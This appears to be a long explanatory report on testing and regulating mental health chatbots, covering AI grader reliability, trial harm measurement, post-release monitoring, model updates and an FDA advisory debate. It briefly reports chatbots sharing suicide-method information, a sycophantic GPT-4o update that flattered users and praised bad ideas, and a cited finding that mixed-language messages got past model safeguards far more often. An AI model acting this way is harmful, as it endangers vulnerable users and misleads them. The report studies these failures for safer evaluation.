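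The researchers ran 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3, all of which newer models have since superseded. According to an AI grader, in half of the conversations the chatbots failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. In 11 they gave no valid 24-hour crisis service when they should have, and in two they shared information about possible methods of suicide.

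### How far graders agree

Two raters can agree often without sharing much judgment. Suppose two clinicians each call 90% of replies safe. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 82% of replies (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Researchers therefore correct for chance. If the clinicians actually agree on 91%, their corrected agreement is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Bentley's team treated 0.7 as the minimum for a reliable rating.

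Clinicians using VERA-MH's scoring guide passed that threshold, but the three psychiatrists in Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, fell far short of it. They used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI replies on eight factors, and disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On one factor, they agreed less than chance would predict.

| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement among people | AI graders' agreement with people |
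|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk | 0.77 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Reese and colleagues | 64 replies to messages showing psychosis | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 replies about a range of conditions | 0.09 to 0.30 | Not tested |

The studies used different statistics, but that can't explain so large a gap. The clinicians who tested VERA-MH worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback during the study. They also answered 30 specific questions about what the chatbot had done. The psychiatrists scored broader qualities, and interviews showed that they had different ideas of good care. One approach put immediate safety first, another aimed to keep the person talking, and a third gave more weight to culture.

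Averaging those scores would produce a number that matches none of the three views. A narrow scoring guide avoids this problem by settling the dispute in advance, but raters can agree on how to apply a rule that is wrong. They might all pass a reply because it contains a hotline number, even if the abrupt referral makes a frightened user close the app. Even with VERA-MH's guide, clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, most often with one giving the best rating and another the worst.

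*VERA-MH* (2026) argues that agreement is now high enough to trust AI graders in general. That conclusion is reasonable for comparing two versions of a chatbot but less reassuring when a single failure matters, because the four AI graders missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that clinicians marked as potentially very harmful.

The psychosis test by Reese and colleagues has a similar weakness. The best AI grader agreed perfectly with the human raters on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check. But on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, a majority vote of three AI graders had an agreement score of only 0.34 with the human raters. Those raters had no clinical training. Every test message also showed psychosis, so the test can't measure whether a chatbot would treat a healthy user as psychotic.

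### How scores shift with the grader

Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, built a framework for rerunning mental health benchmarks under fixed conditions. When they replaced old AI graders with newer ones from the same companies, scores fell although the replies were identical. Empathy and listening scores fell the most, while safety scores changed less. A chatbot's empathy score could therefore fall from one year to the next even if its maker hadn't changed the product.

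Graders from different companies can also disagree about safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a model called ChatPsychiatrist 4.67 out of 10 for safety, while Llama 3.3 gave it 8.71. If a health service required a score of 8, ChatPsychiatrist would pass or fail depending on the grader.

Rankings were steadier, and graders mostly agreed on which models were best and worst. Much of the remaining disagreement between benchmarks came from how they defined a quality. Scores are therefore more useful for comparing chatbots on the same test than for proving that one is safe. Anyone who reports a score should include the grader's exact version, instructions and the definitions it applied.

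### What a pass leaves open

Simulated patients can make a safety test too easy. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps users plan rewarding activities. GPT-4o played both the chatbot and the patients in 48 sessions. Clinical experts rated the chatbot's messages 5.90 out of 6 for safety, but rated the patients only 2.75 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. The simulated patients were often highly compliant, whereas a depressed 16-year-old might reject every suggestion or stop answering.

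VERA-MH's patients seemed more realistic, though clinicians found them repetitive. The patients' openness about suicidal thoughts matched their instructions in only 36.5% of the clinicians' ratings. The test may therefore include too few guarded patients, whose risk is hardest to detect.

A short test can also miss problems that appear in longer conversations. In the replay test by Moore and colleagues, long chat histories made models less likely to discourage self-harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites research in which attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the messages mixed languages. A clinic whose patients switch between Spanish and English needs a test that mixes the two languages.

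The most important limitation of testing a chatbot's replies is that a good reply doesn't guarantee the person's safety. A chatbot may give the right hotline number to someone who doesn't call it, and rating the reply can't show what happened to that person. Developers can also train a chatbot until it passes a public test without making it safer in other situations. Good test results therefore only make it reasonable to start a trial with patients, though poor results are a good reason to delay one.

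### Recording harm in a trial

Researchers need to define harm before the trial starts. Otherwise they may count a hospital admission in the comparison group as a harm but dismiss one in the chatbot group. Trials normally distinguish serious adverse events from other adverse events, and a mental health trial should also measure deterioration.

| Term | Meaning | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | Any unfavorable medical or psychological event during the trial, whether or not the chatbot caused it | Ask both groups the same questions at set times; note the date, severity, outcome and possible link to the chatbot |
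| Serious adverse event | An adverse event that causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability | Report it to the trial's safety team at once, usually within 24 hours; have an independent clinician review the transcript |
| Deterioration | A worsening of symptoms greater than measurement error | Calculate it for every participant and compare the share in each group |

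An adverse event is "serious" because of its consequences, not its intensity. A severe panic attack at home may not be a serious adverse event, while a night in the hospital after self-harm is one even if the injury was minor. Other important medical events also count as serious if the person needs treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes.

To identify deterioration, researchers need to know how much a score varies when nothing has changed. Suppose PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, and repeated scores from people whose depression is stable correlate at 0.84. The smallest change that exceeds measurement error is then

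1.96 × √2 × 5 × √(1 − 0.84) ≈ 5.5 points

Someone whose score rises by 6 points or more has deteriorated by this standard. About 2.5% of people with no real change would show a rise that large by chance, which is one reason to calculate the deterioration rate in both groups. People who get worse may also stop answering questionnaires, so researchers should try to phone everyone who drops out and report how many they couldn't reach.

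These categories miss dangerous replies that cause no harm. If a chatbot tells a woman with bipolar disorder to stop taking lithium and she ignores it, she has had no adverse event, but the next user may follow the advice. Researchers should log such replies separately and, if both groups use a chatbot, read transcripts from both.

#### How few studies look for harm

*A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* (Gaus et al., 2025) covered 132 studies. Only 18% had a protocol for detecting acute risk such as self-harm, and 16% had one for potentially harmful content. Both percentages are of the review's 114 client-facing studies, in which AI supports clients directly, according to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. On average, these studies met 1.3 of 12 criteria for responsible evaluation.

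The percentages may make human trials look worse than they are, because only 36 of the client-facing studies had human participants to protect. But those 36 were poorly suited to finding harm. Half had 42 participants or fewer, 26 had no control group, and 35 recruited people without a diagnosed mental disorder.

*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a smaller review, found the same neglect. Three of the 20 studies it covered briefly mentioned possible harms, and none systematically checked its model's safety with high-risk users. When a study reports no adverse events, readers should therefore first check whether the researchers asked about them.

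### The rule of three

As the size of the Motivista trial showed, seeing no cases of a harm among *n* users still allows a true rate of about 3/*n*. To derive this rule of three, statisticians find the rate *p* at which all *n* users would escape the harm only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The Therabot trial gave the chatbot to 106 people, and the Mindsurf trial gave its app to 982. The table shows the rates of a particular harm that groups like these could rule out if nobody in them suffered it.

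| Users with no cases | True rate could still be | Possible cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | 2.8% | 28,000 |
| 982 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

The calculation should include only people whose outcome the researchers know. In the Mindsurf trial, 82% of participants answered the six-month survey. If the same share of the app group answered it, about 805 women remain and the upper limit rises to almost 0.4%. It could be higher still if women who suffered harm were less likely to answer.

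The rule of three also works best for harms that would almost never happen without the chatbot. Suicide attempts happen in any large group of depressed people, so researchers have to detect an increase. Suppose 1 in 1,000 participants would attempt suicide during a trial anyway, and the chatbot doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each group.

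Developers are unlikely to run a trial large enough to detect rare harms before release. A trial of a few hundred people can rule out common harms, and developers have no excuse for leaving customers to discover those. Rare harms must be studied after release, along with the effects of years of use and the risks to people whom trials usually exclude, such as those who are suicidal.

### Monitoring users after release

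Monitoring after release usually starts with incident reports. According to the FDA, medical device makers, importers, and facilities that use the devices, such as hospitals, must report certain adverse events and product problems. Patients, relatives and clinicians may report voluntarily. Companies whose wellness chatbots fall outside device regulation don't have to report these events, although their users can suffer the same harms.

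Reports of harm can reveal an unexpected problem quickly, but they can't show how common it is, because many people never report and nobody knows how many were exposed. Families and clinicians also need an easy way to report, because a user who has died or become psychotic can't do so. The maker should keep the relevant transcript and the exact version of the chatbot that produced it.

#### Checking symptoms and finding a comparison

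A chatbot can also ask users to complete the PHQ-9 every few weeks. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users answer and 20 of them, or 5%, got worse. If 10% of the 600 who didn't answer also got worse, the total is 80 people, or 8%. The maker should report the response rate with the result and contact a random sample of those who didn't answer.

A health service still needs to know how many patients would have deteriorated without the chatbot. It could introduce the chatbot at its clinics in random order, then compare hospital admissions and symptoms between clinics that have it and those still providing usual care. This costs less than a separate trial because the service already collects much of the data. Comparing users with patients who declined the chatbot would provide weaker evidence, since one group may be more ill than the other.

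#### Reading conversations

Software can scan conversations for dangerous replies, but it raises many false alarms when such replies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a dangerous reply. An AI grader that catches 80% of them would find 80 and miss 20. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the safe conversations, it would add 4,995 false alarms, and clinicians would have to read about 5,000 flagged conversations to find the 80. They should also read a random sample of the conversations that the software did not flag, because otherwise the maker would never learn which dangerous replies the software misses.

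Having people read users' conversations reduces their privacy. Nearly two-thirds of the young users McBain and colleagues surveyed had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If they learn that strangers read their messages, some may stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to a product with no monitoring. A false alarm that sends police to someone's home can also do lasting damage.

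A maker can better protect users' privacy by removing names before review, deleting transcripts after a fixed period and keeping safety data away from its advertising staff. Removing names isn't enough on its own, because a description of a divorce and a workplace can identify someone. The maker also needs a secure way to trace a conversation back to its user when there is immediate danger, and should tell users before their first conversation when a person might read their messages.

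#### Stopping rules

Monitoring protects users only if someone is required to act on the results. With a stopping rule, the maker specifies in advance which results will lead it to pause or withdraw the product. Without one, a company under commercial pressure can keep postponing that decision while it collects more data.

Suppose a maker considers one dangerous reply in 10,000 conversations the most it can accept. Clinicians review a random sample of 10,000 each month, and the maker must pause new sign-ups if they find four or more. The chance of a pause depends on the true rate:

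| Dangerous replies per 10,000 conversations | Chance of a pause in a given month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 96% |

Over a year of monthly checks, a chatbot at the acceptable rate would have about a 21% chance of being paused unnecessarily at least once. A higher threshold would reduce that chance but delay the detection of real problems. A single death or suicide attempt that the chatbot may have encouraged should be enough to start an urgent investigation.

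An independent committee should apply the rule, as in drug trials. It should have options short of shutting the product down, since a sudden closure can distress people who rely on it. The maker could stop accepting new users, return to an earlier version or transfer high-risk users to human care.

### When the tested model is replaced

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Reese and colleagues cite the withdrawal as evidence that AI companies now recognize sycophancy as a safety problem.

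OpenAI said the update did well in its standard tests and that the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable results. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

The product's name stayed the same throughout. Researchers who asked participants to use ordinary ChatGPT that spring could have given them a noticeably different product from one week to the next. A clinician who had recommended it based on an earlier study would have had no warning that it had changed.

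Developers can often avoid unannounced changes by using a dated version of a model, as Kuhlmeier and colleagues did. But the supplier may eventually retire that version. Sprigler and colleagues could not fully reproduce one of three benchmarks because its AI graders were no longer available. Some chatbots in another benchmark scored very differently when the researchers reran them, probably because the current versions behave differently from the originals.

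Publication adds to the delay. The experts who rated Kuhlmeier's chatbot joined the study in August and September 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* warns that published figures on crisis detection may describe models that companies have already replaced. An evaluator should therefore ask which model version each study tested and which one patients would get.

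Refusing all updates would leave the chatbot's known faults in place, and newer models have sometimes handled delusions and suicidal users much better. The maker needs a way to update the chatbot without discarding the existing evidence each time.

### What a change control plan should contain

In the United States, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. The plan lists changes that would otherwise need a new review, and the maker may introduce them if it follows the agreed procedure. For a product that changes by itself, the FDA would examine how specific the planned changes are, what limits apply to automatic updates and how the maker will track performance. It would also examine how users learn about updates and whom the maker must notify if the product stops working as intended.

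A plan entry such as "We will improve the model" is too vague to approve. A usable entry might allow the maker of a depression chatbot to install a new model from its supplier at most twice a year. Before each change, the maker would run the same 2,000 simulated conversations on the old and new versions, use the same graders for both, and have clinicians read every reply that either version got wrong. The entry would also specify the highest acceptable failure rate, who can block the release, and how quickly the maker must be able to restore the old version. The maker should also add tests as new harms emerge, since a plan with only the standard tests could have allowed the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

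The evidence should match what the change could affect:

| Change | Evidence needed before all users get it |
|---|---|
| New number for a crisis service | A check that the number works |
| Reworded instructions or a warmer tone | All safety tests again, and clinicians' review of sample conversations |
| Newer version of the same model | The same tests, then a gradual release with random assignment to the old or new version |
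| A different company's model, or memory of past conversations | A new trial against the version already tested |
| A new disorder, younger users or less supervision by clinicians | A new trial of benefit and harm in the intended users and setting |

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate, so a change of tone may not be merely cosmetic. Changes in the last row alter the claim itself, so software tests alone cannot support them. The FDA says that moving a cleared prescription device to over-the-counter sale would likely require a new submission, because patients would have to use it safely without a professional's directions.

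Randomly assigning users to the old or new version during a gradual release gives the maker a comparison group with little extra work, provided users know that they may get either one. But detecting a modest harm takes many users. If 5% of people deteriorate with the old version and 6% with the new one, the maker would need about 8,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The maker of a popular chatbot could recruit that many quickly, but a small company couldn't, and would have to rely more on transcript review and make fewer changes.

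Comparing each version only with the one before it creates another risk. If each update is allowed to lose up to 0.05 standard deviations of benefit, five updates could all pass and together lose 0.25, most of the 0.3 that a chatbot program might reasonably be expected to provide. The maker should therefore also compare new versions with the one from the original trial. This requires that the original version still runs, so a maker that rents its model needs a contract that keeps the tested version available.

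## How much proof to demand

No affordable trial can rule out every rare harm before a chatbot's release, so someone has to decide how much uncertainty to accept and who should bear it. Clinicians, consumer advocates, developers and economists disagree, and their views fall into four broad categories. All four had defenders at the FDA's advisory committee meeting in November 2025.

### An accountable human

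The strictest view is that no evidence now available could justify leaving therapy to a chatbot. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA committee that no generative AI model can replace the relationship between patient and provider, which she said rests on empathy, consciousness and a shared understanding of life. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues concede that a future model might make fewer dangerous statements, but argue that it would still lack empathy because empathy means experiencing what someone is going through and caring deeply about it.

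A therapist also has legal duties and can lose their license. Moore and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what a chatbot should do when a user makes a credible threat. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI sells a mental health chatbot, wants a licensed professional behind every such product. At his company, a counselor contacts users who report child abuse or threaten to harm themselves or others.

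The American Psychological Association, a different organization from Trainum's, accepts chatbots as a supplement to an ongoing relationship with a therapist but not as a substitute. It also argues that it would be "an abdication of our responsibility" for governments to promote unregulated chatbots instead of investing in human care.

### Proof before release

Other critics would accept an unsupervised chatbot only after its maker has proved that it works. John Torous told the FDA committee that regulators should "assume the worst case scenario", which is that someone dies after bad advice, and let each chatbot's maker prove otherwise. Diana Zuckerman, who trained as a clinical psychologist, said the shortage of affordable therapy "does not mean that anything is better than nothing".

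Their main reason is that people in distress cannot judge the product for themselves. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn primary care providers in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy or bias. Users also can't easily tell from experience whether it helps, because depression rises and falls without treatment. Warning labels may not help much. Zuckerman asked how likely a patient who has refused therapy is to read, understand and remember them.

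Michael Abrams of Public Citizen would put these products in the FDA's highest risk class by default. He also argued that a weak authorization can leave users worse off than no authorization, because a company can use it as a defense when an injured user sues.

### Proof in proportion

A stand-alone treatment for depression could do much more harm than a relaxation app, so many experts would ask for more evidence before accepting it. The American Psychological Association wants products tested in trials "as appropriate to their intended use and risk profiles". Once a product has shown some benefit and no harm, the association wants researchers to compare it with established treatments. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* describes later advice from the association, which says AI can have a role in organizing thoughts, exploring coping strategies and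 preparing for appointments, but still not in replacing a clinician.

Andy Molnar, another speaker at the FDA meeting, proposed three levels:

- **Low risk**, such as general wellness apps: a standard label that states the intended use, the role of AI, the evidence and the main limitations.
- **Moderate risk**, such as help with managing symptoms: a short summary of the evidence, basic performance data and notice of updates.
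- **High risk**, such as diagnosis, treatment or replacing a clinician's judgment: full FDA review, with monitoring after release.

Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, would base the levels on autonomy. He borrowed the idea from automotive engineers, who rank cars on a six-level scale from no automation to full automation. A chatbot would start as a coach for everyday habits, then assist a clinician, and only later make care decisions alone. Developers would gather evidence at each stage before moving to the next.

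### Release with safeguards

The case for early release starts with the lack of access to care. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the FDA committee that most Americans with a mental disorder do not get even minimally adequate treatment, and that the country is "multiple orders of magnitude" short of the providers it needs. The shortage is worse in Mexico, where Angelucci and colleagues report one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, compared with 16 in the United States. In their trial, 37% of sessions with the Mindsurf app started between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., when few therapists see patients.

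If a product works, each month of review also harms people who would have benefited from it, even though we can't identify them. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi detects depression from people's voices, said it took seven years to get from a prototype to live use, while suicide deaths kept rising. Her product might not have prevented any of those deaths, but her general point about delay holds. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, added that prescribed software could shorten the wait for sicker patients by helping people with milder symptoms.

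Experts may also be too pessimistic. Before publishing their results, Angelucci and colleagues asked economists and mental health specialists to forecast them. The experts expected mental health to improve by about 0.12 standard deviations after eight weeks, but it improved by about 0.30 at two months.

Supporters of early release disagree about safeguards. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, favors clear labels, reminders that the product is not a clinician, and referrals in a crisis. He asked the committee to tell the FDA that for wellness products that follow existing guidance, "the benefits of access outweigh any residual risk". Jacobson wants more, including training data that experts have reviewed, tested crisis procedures, and human audits after release. He would have the FDA review how a company develops its models, because a model may be obsolete by the time the agency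 approves it.

### Where the answers part

The four camps make different guesses about whether chatbots draw people away from therapists. Mindsurf users saw therapists more often, while Kai users became less inclined to seek therapy. Angelucci and colleagues' economic model allows for both results. An app can make therapy unnecessary for someone with mild distress, and it can give someone with severe distress enough energy to arrange an appointment. Skipping therapy isn't a loss for someone who has recovered, so researchers need to record how the people who stay away are doing.

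Chatbot use may also change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that four weeks of daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to use it for support. But stated preferences are weak evidence about behavior, so the shift may not lead anyone to cancel an appointment.

Until someone has measured a chatbot's harms, either its maker pays to measure them or its users take the risk. Torous and Abrams put the burden on makers. Hull's labels leave more of it with users, who are supposed to read the chatbot's limits and decide whether to use it. Trainum worries about physicians, who now bear much of the liability for tools they didn't build, and wants regulators to shift it to developers.

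Makers can reasonably object that they may be unable to afford a large trial. Angelucci and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first weeks of use, but a subscription earns money only while people keep paying, so a company may earn little compared with the benefit it provides. Public funding for independent trials would help, and the American Psychological Association asks for it.

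**Products that make no medical claims.** Hull would require little more than transparency from a wellness chatbot. The American Psychological Association wants standards for every kind of tool people use for mental health, "regardless of intent". It also wants independent audits of any AI model meant for wellness or mental health support before the model is released. Jacobson shares part of this concern, although he is a developer. He told the FDA that examining only companies that make medical claims would burden the careful ones and reward those that provide the same support without making such claims.

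### A calculation per 10,000 users

The largest disagreement is about what users would do without the chatbot. The Mexican trial illustrates why this matters. Moderate or worse depression was 12 percentage points less common in the app group, or 1,200 fewer cases per 10,000 users.

We can weigh those cases against harms by measuring both in years of healthy life. Angelucci and colleagues multiply half a year by 0.396, a standard estimate of how much of a healthy year moderate depression takes away, to get 0.198 healthy years per case. They count everyone who drops below the cut-off as fully recovered, so a more cautious value is 0.1.

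The value of a serious harm is an assumption. Suppose the term covers suicide attempts, psychotic episodes and injuries from bad advice. If one in ten ends in a death that costs 40 healthy years, and the others cost one year each, the average is

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 5 healthy years

If users would otherwise get no help, the chatbot gains them 1,200 × 0.1 = 120 healthy years. That benefit disappears if the chatbot causes 120 / 5 = 24 serious harms per 10,000 users.

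Estimates for the other alternatives require further assumptions. Nobody has good figures for a general-purpose chatbot, but suppose it would relieve 1,000 of the same 10,000 people. For therapy, Angelucci and colleagues cite effects from about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for the app. Therapy with an effect of 0.45 would relieve roughly 1,800 people if the number relieved rises in proportion to the effect.

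| What users would do without the chatbot | Extra people it relieves | Healthy years gained | Extra serious harms that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get no care | 1,200 | 120 | 24 |
| Use a general-purpose chatbot | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| See a therapist | −600 | −60 | It would have to prevent 12 |

The same product, with the same effect on its users, can therefore be well worth releasing or a mistake to release. Changing the estimate of therapy's effect can reverse the result in the last row. If that effect is 0.6, the chatbot would have to prevent 24 serious harms to match a therapist, but if it is 0.22, the chatbot could cause about six more serious harms than a therapist and still match one.

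The harms in the table are in addition to those the alternative would cause. If a general-purpose chatbot caused 10 serious harms per 10,000 users, the purpose-built one could cause 14 before it lost its advantage. If the purpose-built one caused only five, it would be the better product even if it relieved no more depression than the general-purpose one, and its maker could justify release on safety alone.

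Users differ in what they would have done without the chatbot. Suppose some would have seen a therapist, the rest would have had no care, and the chatbot causes no serious harm. It would then do more good than harm overall unless more than two-thirds of its users had given up a therapist for it. If the rest would have used a general-purpose chatbot instead, the limit falls to a quarter. Displacement of therapy therefore matters much more once nearly everyone can use ChatGPT.

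The limit also depends on the values used. Using the economists' own value of 0.198 per case doubles the limit for people without care to about 48 serious harms. If every serious harm were a death, the limit would fall to three. The 12-point difference may be too large, because the comparison group was effectively on a waiting list. If the benefit were a third smaller, the limit would fall from 24 to 16.

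Because these limits differ, the amount of safety evidence needed depends on the alternative. By the rule of three, a maker would need about 1,250 users with no serious harm to rule out a rate of 24 per 10,000, and 7,500 to rule out a rate of four. Even if none of the 983 women assigned to Mindsurf had suffered a serious harm, the true rate could have been about 31 per 10,000, which is above the limit in the most favorable case. The largest of the recent trials was therefore too small to show that serious harm was rare enough. This doesn't suggest that Mindsurf is dangerous, since severe depression became less common among its users.

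### Objections, and what would change minds

A rule that every chatbot needs an accountable human helps most those people who have access to such a person. Others may turn to a general-purpose chatbot, for which no clinician is accountable. The human may also be accountable in name only. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist on the FDA committee, asked what would stop a company with a million users from hiring a single professional. Chick replied that companies would need enough license holders for their customers, and that those clinicians should answer for failures. Trainum objects to a similar arrangement, so supporters of human accountability still have to agree on who is accountable.

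Some of these supporters mean "not yet". GAO, for example, reports that experts think it is too early to consider substituting any chatbot for professional care. A large trial in which unsupervised users recovered as often as therapy patients, with no more serious harm, should change these supporters' minds. It would not persuade someone who believes that care requires a being who cares, because that is a belief about what therapy is. A health service could respect that belief by not calling the product therapy, but it would still need to know whether the product relieves depression.

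A requirement to show proof first binds only the companies that submit to it, so a strict rule for purpose-built chatbots may send more people to untested products. The requirement can also be impossible to meet if it extends to rare harms. Zuckerman herself doubts that anyone can evaluate a constantly changing product, and says the FDA lacks the staff to regulate every chatbot.

These problems weaken the case for demanding certainty, but not the case for requiring a controlled trial, which can detect common harms and show whether there is any benefit to weigh against the rare ones. Torous has said he would need to see studies that quantify the risks and a common framework for judging whether each chatbot keeps them low. If a purpose-built chatbot caused fewer serious harms than ChatGPT in a direct comparison, that would also be a strong argument against making people wait.

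Requiring proof in proportion to risk depends on sorting products by risk correctly. Zuckerman told the committee that the line between wellness and illness is unreliable, because ordinary trouble with coping can turn unpredictably into suicidal thoughts. Desmond Ong, a psychologist who studies these models, said that nobody knows how often harmful interactions occur. Regulators would therefore be partly guessing when they assigned risk levels, and companies would have an incentive to argue for the lowest one.

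The American Psychological Association's approach largely avoids this problem because companies cannot escape its safety standards by changing their claims. Molnar's lowest level is more vulnerable to it, because a label does not help a suicidal user when the chatbot misunderstands them. Counts of serious harm for each type of product would show which approach is right. If wellness chatbots harmed people as often as treatment chatbots do, a lighter safety standard for them would be hard to defend.

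The strongest evidence against early release comes from its own supporters' experience. Jacobson described how his team trained a model on conversations from peer support forums. When a tester wrote that he felt depressed, the model replied with a message about crying alone and wanting life to be over. A later version, trained on transcripts of therapy videos, gave clinically appropriate replies only about one time in ten. If the team had released either version because the need was urgent, it could have hurt the people it meant to help. The team instead wrote its own training conversations, then spent two years mainly on safety.

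Mindsurf, the best example of a cheap app that helped people at scale, had safeguards beyond a label. According to Angelucci and colleagues, the company limits its chatbot to mental health topics and regularly tests it with risky prompts. Professionals review a sample of conversations, and a separate system flags signs of acute distress for follow-up. The trial therefore supports releasing products with similar safeguards, but provides little evidence about products without them.

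Companies would also have to measure their chatbots' effects after release, and they may not do so. The neurologist Ray Dorsey told the FDA committee that smartphone apps had already damaged the health of millions with little consequence for their makers. He asked who would report harms from a chatbot that no clinician oversees. Hull said the FDA's relaxed rules during the COVID-19 pandemic had led to no major adverse events, but the lack of reports is reassuring only if someone was checking for harm. He also cited a ten-week study in which 72% of Ash users became less lonely, without mentioning a comparison group.

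Rebecca Haigler and Morgan Bailie of the consulting firm Healthsperien, which represents investors in behavioral health, proposed a federal registry that would follow users of digital mental health tools for six months to several years. The registry would record crises, emergency visits and returns to work. If it included people who used general-purpose chatbots or nothing, it could help estimate the figures that the calculation above had to assume. Supporters of early release should reconsider if the rate of serious harm exceeded the break-even rate for the alternative that users really have, or if a trial found that a purpose-built chatbot was neither safer nor more helpful than ChatGPT.
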